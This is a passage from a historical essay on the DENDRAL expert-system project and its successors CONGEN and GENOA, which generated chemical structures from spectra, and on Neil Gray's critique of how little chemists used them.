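| Ketones | 12 | 1,936 | 5 | 7 |
| Ethers | 27 | 11,428,365 | 21 | 21 |
| Alcohols | 31 | 151,375 | 24 | 41 |
| Amines | 62 | 14,715,813 | 47 | 24 |

The right ketone came first in ten cases and tied for first in the other two. Amines were harder because their nitrogen allows many more isomers, and the planning method that had worked for ketones and ethers was not good enough for them. The group therefore drew up 31 possible surroundings for the nitrogen, each with a set of conditions that the spectrum had to meet. If the spectrum failed any condition, the planner discarded that possibility.

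Even then, the mass spectrum alone left long lists of candidates. For example, N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine is one of the 14,715,813 ring-free amines with twenty carbons. Its nitrogen is bonded to two methyl groups (each a carbon with three hydrogens) and an unbranched chain of eighteen carbons. The mass spectrum reduced the candidates to 1,284,792, and the number of methyl groups, read from the NMR spectrum, reduced them to one. In bits, the unit Elyashberg and colleagues use, the mass spectrum supplied about 3.5 and the methyl count about 20.3. Feigenbaum and colleagues comment that human experts could have got no further with the mass spectrum than the program did.

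The methyl count narrows the candidates so much here because the chain has no branches. Each branch in a carbon chain usually ends in another methyl group, so a molecule with the fewest possible methyl groups must be unbranched. Most of the largest molecules in the tables are unbranched. For branched molecules the count left more possibilities, and every ether, alcohol or amine with more than three final candidates was branched. The reduction from millions to one is therefore a poor guide to how the program would do on a branched molecule of the same size.

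The tables also include compounds that the group had used to improve the rules. According to Buchanan and colleagues, whenever a test run failed, the chemists studied the output and the programmers changed the program. In an earlier publication, the program had excluded the right structure for two of the twelve ketones, 2-methyl-3-octanone and 4-nonanone. The 1971 table has both in first place, and according to a footnote, the general rules had since changed. The table therefore shows that the revised rules fit these ketones, but it gives less evidence about how often those rules would exclude the right structure for a new ketone.

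Researchers extended the method to molecules with several rings by applying it to estrogens, a family of steroid hormones. Estrogens share a skeleton of eighteen carbons, so the planner only had to work out where the remaining atoms were attached. The chemist supplied the skeleton and five ways it usually breaks. For each break, the planner tried every way of dividing the remaining atoms between the two pieces and looked for the corresponding peaks.

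In the 1980 book's example, the molecule has two oxygens. One break showed that exactly one of them was somewhere on carbons 1 to 10. The other breaks ruled out carbons 11 to 16 and carbon 18, so the second oxygen had to be on carbon 17. A chemist who knew that the sample came from a natural source could place the first oxygen on carbon 3, where natural estrogens typically have one.

The planner could even handle unseparated mixtures of estrogens. Their peaks overlap, and tracking which peak might belong to which compound is too much work to do thoroughly by hand. Lindsay and colleagues report that the program correctly identified the number of compounds in such mixtures and their structures. Its success depended on advance knowledge that every compound in the mixture was an estrogen. They note that for many unknown compounds, chemists have no such experience with the class.

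### Learning the rules from known spectra

Getting rules from chemists was slow, and Buchanan and colleagues called it one of the biggest bottlenecks in the project in their 1969 memo. *Beyond Heuristic DENDRAL*, by Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, presented the first steps towards a program that would form such rules itself. This program, Meta-DENDRAL, looked for rules that connected molecules of known structure to their spectra.

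It had three parts. The first, INTSUM, used the half-order theory to list the ways each molecule could break, and matched the resulting masses to the measured peaks. It then counted how often each kind of break had a matching peak across all the molecules. The second, RULEGEN, began with a very general rule, in effect that any bond breaks, and made it more specific by adding details of the surrounding atoms. It kept the details that improved the rule's support in the data. The third, RULEMOD, checked the rules for predicted peaks that did not appear. It merged rules that overlapped, adjusted others and removed those that explained nothing new.

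Meta-DENDRAL rediscovered rules that chemists had already published for amines and estrogens. It then found new rules for ketoandrostanes, which are steroids with one, two or three ketone groups. The researchers published the new rules in a chemistry journal in 1976, and the PREDICTOR could use them directly.

They still depended on the chemists' assumptions, however, because INTSUM could only consider breaks that the half-order theory allowed. If a peak came from a process outside those limits, the program either left it unexplained or attributed it to a permitted break that happened to give the same mass. A large collection of spectra would not necessarily correct a wrong attribution, because it could recur in every molecule of the class.

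### How independent was the checker?

The PREDICTOR tested candidates that the planner had let through, but both used the same mass spectrum and rules from the same chemists. The 1969 memo by Buchanan and colleagues describes the planner's theory as a simpler version of the PREDICTOR's that was "hopefully compatible" with it. Feigenbaum and colleagues explain that, for amines, the group had converted all the PREDICTOR's relevant theory into special rules for the planner. This made the program much faster. An amine took about half a second, while a ketone or an ether took a few minutes. But when the plan left only one candidate, a test based on the same theory could add little.

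Suppose the chemists were wrong and some ethyl ketones give only a small peak at mass 72. If the unknown compound were one of these, the planner would put the ethyl ketone fragment on BADLIST and the generator would never build the right structure. The PREDICTOR could not correct this, because it only tests structures the generator has built. It would rank the remaining candidates as usual and put a wrong one first. If the PREDICTOR contained the same mistake, restoring the right structure to the list would not help much, because its predicted spectrum would not match the measured one.

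Buchanan and colleagues acknowledged in *Heuristic DENDRAL* that the program might bypass the correct structure. The generator was still provably complete, but only for structures that satisfied the plan. The later planner had a safeguard that relaxed its criteria and tried again if its constraints ruled out every structure. This safeguard was not triggered when a false constraint excluded the correct structure but left a few wrong candidates.

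The planner also left the PREDICTOR with harder candidates to test. The wrong structures that reached it already agreed with the main peaks, as the two rivals of 3-octanone did, so its false acceptance rate would be higher on them than on isomers picked at random from the original 698. To tell such candidates apart, the program had to use parts of the spectrum that the planner had not used, or other measurements.

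A second kind of measurement was the better remedy. Gustav Schroll, a chemist working with the group, helped add a program that predicted NMR spectra, so Heuristic DENDRAL could rank candidates without relying on the theory of mass spectra. A mistake about how ketones break would not affect an NMR prediction. The benefit was smaller where the planner had already used the NMR spectrum to count methyl groups, since a wrong count could exclude the right structure before either test. Another addition, REACT, predicted the products each candidate would form in a given reaction, and the chemist could then try that reaction in the laboratory.

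### Why a mismatch could not repair a candidate

When a candidate's predicted spectrum differed from the measured one, Heuristic DENDRAL discarded the candidate or ranked it lower. It did not use the difference to improve the candidate, and the comparison did not affect what the generator built.

One reason is that chemists can use the theory to work out which fragments a structure should produce, but, as Lindsay and colleagues point out, they cannot run the calculation backwards from the fragments to the structure. The same process can happen at several places in a molecule, and several processes can contribute to one peak. The planner's rules did lead from peaks to fragments, but chemists had to supply them separately for each class. Neural networks can now learn the backward step from examples, and *SpecTUS* (2025) describes one that translates this kind of mass spectrum directly into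 a structure.

Suppose the program had tried to explain the spectrum of 3-octanone with 4-octanone, whose carbonyl is one place further along the chain. Breaking 4-octanone next to its carbonyl gives fragments with masses of 71 and 85, which become 43 and 57 when they lose carbon monoxide. The measured spectrum has peaks at all four masses, three of them tall. The agreement is misleading because a carbonyl has the same mass, to the nearest whole number, as two carbons with four hydrogens. The peak at 57 could be a chain of four carbons, as in 4-octanone, or an ethyl group with a carbonyl, as in 3-octanone.

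There are also mismatches, such as a tall peak at 99 in the measured spectrum, which 4-octanone would not produce by breaking next to its carbonyl. A fragment of mass 99 means that the molecule has lost 29 units, the mass of an ethyl group, which could come off in many places. Moving the carbonyl would account for the peak, but so would several other changes, and each would also alter peaks that already fit. The program would have to try the changes one by one and predict a spectrum for each, which is again generate-and-test.

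The group tried using the PREDICTOR earlier, to check each partial structure as the generator built it. Feigenbaum and colleagues give two reasons why this failed. The PREDICTOR was too slow to run so often. It was also most informative about the ends of a molecule, but the generator started from the centre, so the structure was almost complete before the theory could rule anything out.

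## 1975 to 1985: chemists set the constraints in CONGEN and GENOA

Heuristic DENDRAL could plan only for classes of compounds whose rules chemists had already supplied. In the mid-1970s the Stanford group got around this by handing the planning to the user. Their new program, CONGEN (from "constrained generation"), contained the 1974 generator for molecules with rings. A chemist used any available measurements to decide what the molecule must and must not contain, and CONGEN listed every structure that met these constraints. Djerassi, Smith and colleagues (1982), in *The DENDRAL Project*, explain that they left interpretation and judgement to the chemist because these were harder to program. The computer did the work that people find hardest to do by hand, above all listing every possibility.

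### Building with fragments

A CONGEN user begins by defining superatoms. The 1974 generator already treated ring systems as superatoms internally, but in CONGEN a superatom can be any connected fragment that the chemist believes is present. The program joins the superatoms and the leftover atoms in every possible way and rejects results that break a constraint. It then replaces each superatom with its real atoms, a step called imbedding. It has to test the constraints again because imbedding can reveal a forbidden feature, such as a very small ring.

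Lindsay and colleagues print a session for a molecule with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O. It has twelve hydrogens fewer than a ring-free molecule with only single bonds, so its rings and double bonds add up to six. The chemist has the following information:

- The molecule has a carbonyl group in a ring of five carbons, with three hydrogens on the two carbons next to it.
- It has two double bonds between carbons, with four hydrogens on them, and no other multiple bonds.
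- Single and double bonds do not alternate, and no carbon between two of the double bonds (counting the carbonyl) carries a hydrogen.
- Only two carbons have no hydrogens. One is the carbonyl carbon, and the other belongs to a carbon–carbon double bond.
- There are no methyl groups.
- There are no rings of three or four atoms.

The three double bonds leave room for three rings, and the chemist knows one of them. The superatom Z stands for this ring with its carbonyl, and V stands for a pair of doubly bonded carbons. This reduces the thirteen non-hydrogen atoms to six units: one Z, two V's and three single carbons. CONGEN found 18 ways to join them.

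Next the program expanded Z into its ring of atoms. It now had to choose a ring carbon for each unit joined to Z, either beside the carbonyl or further round, so one structure could become several. One of the carbons beside the carbonyl has a single hydrogen, so it must bond to something outside the ring. The constraints rule out a V there, because the hydrogen would then sit between two double bonds. A structure in which all of Z's neighbours were V's therefore gave no result. The 18 structures gave between zero and four results each, for a total of 29.

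Expanding the V's lengthened the list again, because a V with two neighbours can have both on the same carbon or on different carbons. The 29 structures each gave one to three results, making a final list of 47.

### Fragments that may overlap

Superatoms in CONGEN could not share atoms, but chemists often knew that a molecule contained two fragments without knowing whether they overlapped. They then had to choose fragments too small to overlap, or run the program separately for each possible overlap. The same was true when one signal had two possible explanations. *Resource-Related Research*, Djerassi's application for funding from 1980 to 1985, proposed a successor called GENOA, for "Generation with Overlapping Atoms", with CONGEN as one of its components. GENOA worked through the overlaps and alternatives automatically. It also accepted constraints one at a time and displayed the partial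 structures after each, whereas CONGEN needed all the constraints at the start and could display only finished structures.

Djerassi and colleagues demonstrate GENOA on warburganal, C₁₅H₂₂O₃, which deters insects from feeding and comes from the bark of the East African plant *Warburgia ugandensis*. Chemists already knew its structure, so the example reconstructs how the program could have helped. The first constraint was a hydroxyl group (OH) on a carbon without hydrogens. The second was an aldehyde group (CHO), also attached to a carbon without hydrogens. The two groups could be on the same carbon or different ones, so GENOA produced two partial structures.

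| Constraint | Partial structures |
|---|---|
| Hydroxyl on a carbon without hydrogens | 1 |
| Aldehyde next to a carbon without hydrogens | 2 |
| Aldehyde next to a carbon–carbon double bond | 2 |
| Exactly four carbons with double bonds | 2 |
| At least three methyls on carbons without hydrogens | 17 |
| No carbon with three methyls and one other neighbour | 15 |
| Exactly three methyls | 14 |
| No methyl on the carbon with the hydroxyl | 6 |
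| A chain of carbons identified by NMR | 9 |
| Exactly four CH₂ groups | 9 |
| Three of the CH₂ groups in a row | 9 |
| No ring of three carbons | 9 |

Adding a required fragment can increase the number of partial structures, because the fragment may fit in several ways, even as it reduces the number of finished molecules that remain possible. GENOA completed the nine partial structures in every possible way and obtained 42 molecules, of which number 16 was the known structure of warburganal. Djerassi and colleagues remark that no chemist would have found all 42 without a program, and that anyone who did could not have been sure the list was complete.

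They then compared the 42 candidates with 55 skeletons and parts of skeletons from the same family of natural products. Only structure 16 contained a complete known skeleton. Next they ranked the candidates by using the half-order theory to explain the mass spectrum. Structures 16 and 17 tied for first with a score of 24, and the next best score was 17. A second program predicted carbon NMR spectra from a library of about 20,000 atomic surroundings in known compounds. It also ranked structure 16 first, but the best ten or fifteen scores were too close to be decisive. Structure 17 was not in its top ten. Until then, the carbon spectrum had supplied only crude constraints, such as the number of CH₂ groups, so this ranking drew on information that the generator had not used. Djerassi and colleagues treated none of these results as proof. The proof came from chemists who had made the compound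 in the laboratory.

### What the guarantee depends on

According to Lindsay and colleagues, CONGEN excludes structures only for the reasons stated in the constraints. The 1974 proof therefore guarantees that the right structure is on the list if the molecular formula and every constraint are true, but the program cannot test whether they are. In the C₁₂H₁₄O session, the ban on rings of three or four atoms was an explicit assumption. If the sample had contained such a ring, all 47 structures would have been wrong.

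The warburganal example shows how easily a user could miss a wrong constraint. Without the last constraint in the table, the ban on three-carbon rings, GENOA would have produced 57 structures instead of 42. If the sample had been one of the 15 structures this constraint excluded, and the chemist had drawn the same conclusions from its spectra, GENOA would have returned the same 42 structures and none would have been correct.

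The evidence for that constraint was fairly good, because the spectrum had none of the signals that such rings produce. Other constraints were less secure. One of them, the ban on a methyl next to the hydroxyl, rested partly on chemical shifts. The three methyl signals were at 1.10, 1.00 and 0.96 ppm, whereas methyls in that position typically appear at 1.3 ppm or above. Djerassi and colleagues call this constraint plausible but unproven.

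Djerassi and colleagues inferred the chain of carbons from a decoupling experiment. Hydrogens on neighbouring carbons split each other's NMR signals, and irradiating one removes the splitting it causes in the others. When they irradiated the hydrogen at 7.26 ppm, the signals at 2.58 and 2.33 ppm became simpler, so those hydrogens were its neighbours. They traced the chain one carbon further in the same way, to a hydrogen at 1.88 ppm. They regard such positive results as beyond question. But the constraint they entered also required that the last carbon in the chain have two neighbours without hydrogens, because its signal showed no further splitting. They call this reasonable but not conclusively proven, and warn that they may have over-interpreted the data.

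To see how much depended on these readings, they used only what the spectra showed unambiguously. They allowed methyls next to the hydroxyl, assumed nothing about the end of the chain, and kept only one restriction on the CH₂ groups. About 2,000 structures fitted. The less certain readings had supplied about 5.6 bits, and if any of them had been false, the right structure would have been among the roughly 1,960 that GENOA did not build when it used them.

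Elyashberg and colleagues give a logical reason why some constraints are safer than others. Experiments can establish that a fragment always produces certain signals, so if those signals are missing, the fragment is too. But a fragment inferred from a signal that is present is only a hypothesis. The molecule probably contains one of the fragments known to cause the signal, but the cause could be a fragment that nobody has studied. Even arguments from missing signals are sound only if the rule has no exceptions. Neighbouring hydrogens sometimes split each other's signals too weakly to see, which is one way the reading of the chain's last carbon could have been wrong.

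Elyashberg and colleagues also require the constraints to be consistent with one another. Inconsistency is the easier fault to notice, because no structure can satisfy contradictory constraints and the list of structures is therefore empty.

The more constraints a chemist sets, the more likely it is that at least one is false. If each of the twelve in the table had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve were true, and hence that the right structure was on the list, would be 78%. Later NMR methods supplied many more constraints for each molecule, some of them false.

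A chemist can limit the danger by running the program with and without a doubtful constraint, which takes little time and uses no sample. The ban on three-carbon rings reduced 57 structures to 42, a gain of 0.44 bits. Assuming that warburganal had one of two skeletons common in its family would have reduced the 2,000 structures to 80, a gain of 4.6 bits. A constraint that removes as few candidates as the ring ban is worth entering only if the chemist is almost certain of it.

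A chemist can enter even a true constraint incorrectly. For warburganal, the user had to specify that the carbon with the hydroxyl had only single bonds. Otherwise GENOA would have accepted enols, in which the hydroxyl is on a doubly bonded carbon. A constraint that is too loose in this way adds wrong candidates, which later tests may remove, but one that is too strict can permanently exclude the right structure.

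### How far constraints can reach

Constraints limit the combinatorial explosion because the number of possible structures depends mostly on how many units the generator has to join. Lindsay and colleagues found that CONGEN worked well when it combined eight to ten atoms and superatoms at a time. With large superatoms, the whole molecule could have around 100 atoms. But the chemist first had to establish those large fragments from the data, and when the data supported only small ones, the number of possible structures exploded again.

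Constraints interact, so a user could rarely predict how long the list of structures would be. CONGEN let the chemist interrupt a run and ask for a rough estimate of how much remained. If it had produced 200 structures and was only 5% finished, the full list would have about 4,000, and the chemist needed more constraints. Logically equivalent sets of constraints could take very different amounts of computing time, so the group wrote a program to turn the user's version into a more efficient one.

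Elyashberg and colleagues also express progress as a fraction. Identifying one of N equally likely isomers takes log₂(N) bits, and narrowing them to n supplies log₂(N/n), so the fraction of the information already extracted is

q = 1 − log₂(n)/log₂(N).

With N = 10²⁰ and n = 100, identifying the structure takes 66.4 bits, of which 6.6 are still missing, so q is 0.9. The chemist has 90% of the information and still has 100 candidates. Ten billion would remain at 50%, and ten thousand would remain at 80%.

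The measure is hard to use for larger molecules because N is seldom known. It also depends on the right structure still being on the list. If a false constraint cuts 100 candidates to 10, q rises from 90% to 95% even if the right structure was among the 90 removed.

Lindsay and colleagues thought the program made an important contribution only when it left perhaps a dozen to a hundred candidates, which they called "a rather small window". If only a few were left, they thought, the problem had possibly been easy enough for the chemist to solve unaided, and if a thousand or more were left, it was still virtually unsolved. For a molecule with 10²⁰ isomers, the window corresponds to values of q between 90% and about 95%.

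The 42 candidates for warburganal fall inside the window, but the 2,000 that fitted the unambiguous data are far outside it, so only the less certain constraints made the list short enough to examine. Lindsay and colleagues describe the same temptation in ordinary laboratory work, where a chemist with too many possibilities and no more data available may "invent" data by assuming, for example, that a new compound belongs to the same class as everything else from its source. Such assumptions are often right, but the guarantee then depends on them as much as on the measurements.

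The lower edge of the window may be too pessimistic, because a chemist who finds one good structure unaided doesn't know whether others would fit equally well. If a complete generator returns only that structure, the chemist can rule out the others, provided that the constraints are true.

### Checking a dozen published papers

Lindsay and colleagues suggested using the generator to check structures that chemists had already found. If the generator excludes the chemist's structure, either the analysis or the statement of the constraints must contain an error. If it lists that structure among several, the stated evidence is not enough to determine which one is correct.

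The group tried this informally on about a dozen published papers, entering the constraints that each paper reported. The program often found other structures that fitted them. In all but one case, though, further experimental data showed that the chemist's structure was correct. In the remaining case, the chemist agreed that he had overlooked a few of the program's alternatives and that they might be correct.

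One explanation is that the chemists knew more than they had written down. Luck is unlikely to explain the result. If each of twelve papers had left two equally likely structures and the chemists had guessed, their chance of being right at least eleven times would have been only about 0.3%. Lindsay and colleagues mention the possibility that the chemists used unreported constraints, or knowledge that would not fit the program's constraint language. For example, the chemists who first proposed warburganal's structure had compared its spectra with those of related compounds of known structure. A GENOA user could not easily have entered a resemblance between whole spectra as a required or forbidden fragment.

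The other reading is that the published arguments were weaker than their conclusions. Both readings can be true, because a chemist can know the right answer and still publish an argument that doesn't exclude the alternatives. Readers without the same background then have to trust the author's judgement. That judgement partly relies on expecting new compounds to resemble known ones, which is usually correct but fails for unusual compounds.

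The audit was too small to show how often such judgement fails. Even if one published structure in ten were wrong, a random sample of twelve papers would contain no wrong structures 28% of the time. Lindsay and colleagues also do not explain how they chose the papers.

Djerassi had sought funds for the programs by promising that they would let scientists solve structures more accurately, "in the sense of ensuring that all plausible alternatives have been considered". Many of the audited papers did not meet that standard, although nearly all of their structures were right. Lindsay and colleagues thought that routine checks before publication could make papers more accurate and complete, if the computing did not cost too much. Such checks would also have encouraged authors to state what they had left out, because the alternatives would stay on the list until someone entered a reason to remove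 them.

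## 1980 to 1993: why most chemists did not use the programs

Few chemists used CONGEN or GENOA, either to find a structure or to check one before publication. Among AI researchers, however, DENDRAL was one of the most admired programs of its time. Neil Gray, who had worked on the project, attacked this reputation in a manuscript subtitled "The Myth and the Reality", which a journal published in 1988. In *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, Gray (1987) concluded that the project had succeeded more "in the minds of the believers" than in the laboratory.

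### A famous program

DENDRAL owed its fame mainly to its design. When the project began, many AI researchers were looking for general methods of reasoning. Heuristic DENDRAL combined a fairly simple procedure with many specific rules from chemists. It worked well enough to become a model for expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task. MYCIN, a direct descendant, diagnosed infectious diseases and advised on drugs. By the mid-1980s expert systems were an industry, and some AI researchers had begun to worry about the publicity. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) partly blamed flamboyant terms like "artificial intelligence" for "unrealistic expectations".

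Some claims about DENDRAL were strong. Freiherr (1980) wrote in *The Seeds of Artificial Intelligence*, a booklet for the US National Institutes of Health, that some programs for medical diagnosis and chemical structure analysis "can already rival human capabilities". Freiherr thanks Lederberg, Feigenbaum and Buchanan for help with the booklet. Gray quotes an unnamed author's claim that DENDRAL "surpasses all humans at its task".

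In August 1985 Randall Davis, an AI researcher at MIT, was about to join a conference panel with Stuart Dreyfus, who, with his brother Hubert, had criticised expert systems. According to Davis (1985), the brothers had responded to a published remark that DENDRAL did better than an expert chemist in some areas by saying that this was no great achievement, since most chemists don't read mass spectra. Davis needed evidence for claims like this one, so he e-mailed Buchanan and Lederberg to ask whether there were specific kinds of molecule for which DENDRAL was as good as an expert in mass spectra.

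Buchanan (1985) was cautious in comparing DENDRAL with chemists. He believed it had done as well as the postdoctoral researchers in Djerassi's laboratory, whom he called "experts-in-training", but the only cases he named were two families of steroids, the estrogens and the ketoandrostanes. He said Feigenbaum liked to call DENDRAL better than the world's best chemists, and he thought this was true in some senses. He also accepted the Dreyfus brothers' point that chemists could do things DENDRAL could not.

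### How the programs compared with chemists

The group had compared the program with chemists in July 1969, in a test that Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum (1969) describe in *Understanding the Information Processes of Scientific Inference*. Djerassi gave the members of his graduate seminar three mass spectra to interpret. He told them only the molecular formula of each compound and that none of the molecules had rings. The program received the same information.

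| Spectrum | Program | Graduate students | Postdoctoral researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | One right, one close | Close |
| 2 | Right | Right structure within sets of two and four | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Not reported | Right structure within a set of two |

The program took about two to five minutes for each spectrum, and the chemists took between 15 and 40.

The program got two of the three spectra right, which was better than the postdoctoral researcher did, but three spectra are very few. A program that could solve only half of such problems would get at least two out of three right half the time. Buchanan and colleagues call it a small experiment. They also cite some "admittedly sympathetic" mass spectrometrists, who thought that the program performed as well as graduate students and postdoctoral researchers within its limited domain. None of the world's best chemists took part,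 so the test provides no evidence about how the program compares with them.

Stronger versions of the claim have persisted since the project ended. The National Library of Medicine's historical essay *Computers, Artificial Intelligence, and Expert Systems in Biomedical Research* says, without citing a test, that DENDRAL was faster than an expert in mass spectra and about as accurate.

According to Gray, the group also asked postdoctoral researchers to list structures, and they did less well than the generator. Masinter, Sridharan and colleagues (1973), in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference*, remark that writing out every isomer by hand without repeating any is onerous even in simple cases. Raymond Carhart, one of CONGEN's developers, once checked the program by listing about 3,000 structures for a formula with six or seven carbons. Buchanan recalls that Carhart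 missed some and included a few twice because he had overlooked their symmetries. In Buchanan's opinion, only Lederberg had more experience of this kind of work at the time.

Gray did not dispute these results, but he objected that no chemist faces such tasks. Chemists interpreting a spectrum usually know where the sample came from and how it was isolated. When they look for possible structures, they usually have a few distinct fragments to join, which is a different problem from arranging many identical atoms. Gray thought chemists who read the original reports understood this, because they knew how small a part of structure elucidation the tasks represented. Readers from other fields did not, and came away believing that DENDRAL was more expert than postdoctoral scientists.

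This is a convincing criticism of the 1969 test. Giving both sides the same information made the test a fair measure of how well they could read a mass spectrum, but it also took away the chemists' main advantage, their background knowledge. For warburganal, for example, assuming one of two skeletons common in its family would have cut about 2,000 possible structures to 80.

The objection is weaker against the generator, because people also miss possibilities when they join fragments. The 42 candidates for warburganal came from fragments, and Djerassi and colleagues doubted that any chemist could have found them all without a program. The author index of IUPAC, the international union of chemists, lists Gray as a co-author of their paper.

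Buchanan also described a more realistic test, though without human competitors. A collaborator in Europe sent the group the mass spectra of about five mixtures and told them only that every component was an estrogen. This gave the program the kind of background knowledge a chemist would have had, and nobody at Stanford knew the answers beforehand. DENDRAL identified all the components. In one or two mixtures it also suggested an extra component, which the collaborator acknowledged could have been residue from an earlier sample in the instrument.

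Gray doubted that this success would carry over to many other compounds. The planner assumed that the groups attached to a skeleton would not substantially change how the skeleton broke, which was true of simple estrogens but not of molecules in general. Where it was true, he added, other kinds of spectra would solve the problem more easily.

### Gray's explanation for the lack of use

For years, chemists at other institutions could run CONGEN over a network on SUMEX-AIM, a shared computer at Stanford. Gray reports that an attempt to measure this use found only about eight applications that cited the program. A company called Molecular Design sold GENOA, but it was a minor and not very successful product.

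Eight is probably an underestimate, since chemists may not cite every program they use and companies often keep their results private. Lindsay and colleagues mention a few dozen applications by the Stanford group alone, many of them informal collaborations. The subjects included insect secretions, sterols from marine organisms, and compounds in the body fluids of patients who might have inherited metabolic disorders. Once other chemists were using CONGEN without supervision, the group could no longer count the applications. The two figures are compatible, and both are small for a program that had been available for about ten years.

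Gray's main explanation was that chemists rarely had a problem that suited the programs. For example, they often wanted to know what sort of pollutant a sample contained. A chemist only needed to assign the pollutant to a broad class, such as chlorinated biphenyls, using the sample's origin and a few quick tests. These data were too sparse to constrain a generator, and the chemist did not need the exact structure.

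Full structure elucidation was done in laboratories that studied natural products, but even there it took up little of the working day. According to Gray, a typical graduate student spent most of the time isolating compounds that turned out to be already known. Only three or four a year were new. Gray thought students were unlikely to let a computer work out the structures of these new compounds, because that was "the only 'fun' part of the work". They also seldom needed a computer, because they knew how organisms make such compounds and could usually infer enough about the skeleton to solve the problem without considering hundreds of candidates.

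The argument about fun fits Heuristic DENDRAL better than CONGEN, which left the interpretation of the spectra to the chemist. CONGEN took over the listing of possible structures, and probably no chemist missed writing out 3,000 of them by hand. Still, some may have enjoyed fitting the fragments together like a jigsaw puzzle.

Gray also argued that the programs' fame had little to do with the parts that chemists could use. He considered CONGEN, GENOA and the program for stereoisomers the most valuable to chemists, but thought that they had "essentially no AI content". He wrote that even their use by every chemist would not have shown that AI techniques worked. In the programs that did apply rules, the rules were often a small part of the code. Much of the rest handled things like files, the user interface and the comparison of molecular graphs.

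Lindsay and colleagues agree that CONGEN was the most generally useful program, but they define AI more broadly. They count an algorithm designed specifically for molecular graphs as a form of specialised knowledge, and they take DENDRAL's success as evidence of how much such knowledge matters. The disagreement is partly about the definition of AI. Chemists found the generator, whose completeness the group had proved, the most useful part, while the rules inspired expert systems.

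Gray was harsher about Meta-DENDRAL, which in his view never derived any new knowledge. In 1976 the group had published its rules for ketoandrostanes as new, so "never" looks too strong. His more interesting objection was that the rules did little to tell candidates apart. Meta-DENDRAL favored processes with support across its example compounds. But if nearly all members of a class break in the same way, observing that break does little to identify which member is in the sample. A checker that relied on such rules would seldom reject the right structure, but it would accept most of the wrong ones from the same class.

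He did credit the project with advancing the mathematics of labelling graphs and with producing algorithms that specialists at companies like Molecular Design were still using and developing. He thought its greatest achievement may have been to show people that computers could do more than calculate and process data.

### The group's reply

The journal *Chemometrics and Intelligent Laboratory Systems* asked Djerassi to review the manuscript. In a Stanford University memorandum dated 3 December 1987, he called its conclusions "quite devastating" and asked whether Feigenbaum, Lederberg or Dennis Smith would referee the paper. All three had worked on the programs Gray was criticising.

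A week later, Buchanan (1987) told Feigenbaum and Lederberg that Gray's comments were "full of half-truths and innuendos". He complained about the tone and the unattributed quotations but did not challenge any particular figure. He worried that a review from the AI side might sound self-serving, and suggested putting pressure on Smith, who had hired Gray. In a postscript he admitted that Gray had sent him an early draft for comment and that he had never returned it, partly because he thought Gray had an agenda and would not change his mind.

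In 1988 the journal published the group's reply, *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs: Myth or Mythunderstanding?*, by Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg. The archive records give its title and authors but not its arguments, so the best available guide to the group's position is the 1993 retrospective, which the same three wrote with Lindsay.

In their retrospective, Lindsay and colleagues maintain that the programs were useful when the group itself ran them, and that the full system rivalled "non-expert chemists" on the classes of compounds it had rules for. They concede most of what Gray had said about how little the programs were used. They call the programs' impact on organic chemistry "quite limited" and think few chemists probably even knew the programs existed. Only a few laboratories had used the whole system. GENOA was still on sale, but nobody had worked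 on it for many years.

Their explanation resembles Gray's. The programs worked best on smaller problems, where expert chemists needed less help, and the experts could often reduce larger problems enough to solve them with pencil and paper. Many expert systems are useful because they let less experienced people do a specialist's work. But hard structures usually went to experts anyway, and a non-expert with an easier problem, such as identifying a poison, could often look up the spectrum in a library.

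None of this hurt DENDRAL's standing in AI much. In December 1990 its developers and admirers held a symposium for its 25th anniversary. The programme, printed with Lederberg's memoir, lists 25 daytime speakers, including Bobrow and Stefik, who had warned about inflated expectations four years earlier. Djerassi gave an after-dinner talk titled "Facts and Fiction".

### Ten possible reasons

Lindsay and colleagues end their discussion of CONGEN with ten "speculations" about why chemists did not use DENDRAL more widely. Most of them concern cost, need, habit or professional pride.

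| Kind of reason | What Lindsay and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|
| Cost | The hardware and software are too expensive. Learning the system takes too much time. It may pay for a whole company but not for one person. Companies do not share resources. Parts of the system are easier to sell than the whole. |
| Need | Chemists do not think they need an exhaustive list. They do not consider the program's niche important enough. |
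| Habit | Chemists do not know the program exists. They spend much of their time in the laboratory and use it too little to appreciate its value, as with a fire alarm. They feel that "That is not the way it is done". |
| Pride | Chemists distrust tools "not invented here", or feel that thinking is their job and machines cannot do it. |

The retrospective treats the last entry in the habit row and everything in the last row as a single reason. Not knowing that a program exists is only loosely a matter of habit, but it fits the other rows even less well.

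Hardware prices do not fully explain why most chemists did not use the programs, because those with network access could run CONGEN on Stanford's computer. Companies worried about secrecy, since an unknown compound might be a trade secret and CONGEN had no protection beyond what the shared computer normally provided. Lindsay and colleagues acknowledged that industrial users would want more protection.

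The time needed to learn the program was probably a bigger obstacle. A student with three or four new compounds a year would have had few chances to practise. Until the group wrote its program for rephrasing constraints, users might also have needed help from a local expert to run CONGEN efficiently.

The best-supported explanation is that chemists did not need the programs, since Gray and the retrospective agree on this despite taking opposite sides of the dispute. The group's audit of published papers also supports it, because in all but one of about a dozen cases the chemist had found the right structure without the program. Chemists who believed they rarely overlooked the right structure had little use for a guarantee against overlooked alternatives. That belief came into question only later, as chemists learned more about errors in published structures.

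There is much less evidence about pride. The National Library of Medicine's essay describes many scientists and physicians as "skeptical or uninterested" when researchers offered them expert systems, but they could have had reasons other than pride. Neither Gray nor the retrospective cites a survey of chemists. The two may be describing the same behaviour, since "that's my job" and "that's the fun part" are both reasons to keep a task for oneself. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that helping people with a problem is more realistic than doing their jobs for them, partly because helping lowers some of their psychological resistance.

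### What counted as proof

Gray considered the lack of proof a basic limitation, although it is not among the ten reasons. In his view, generating and ranking candidates did not prove a structure, so even a successful run left the problem unfinished. He named X-ray crystallography and the newer NMR methods for tracing a molecule's skeleton as two kinds of evidence that would finish it. For warburganal, Djerassi and colleagues had relied on a third kind, synthesizing the compound in the laboratory.

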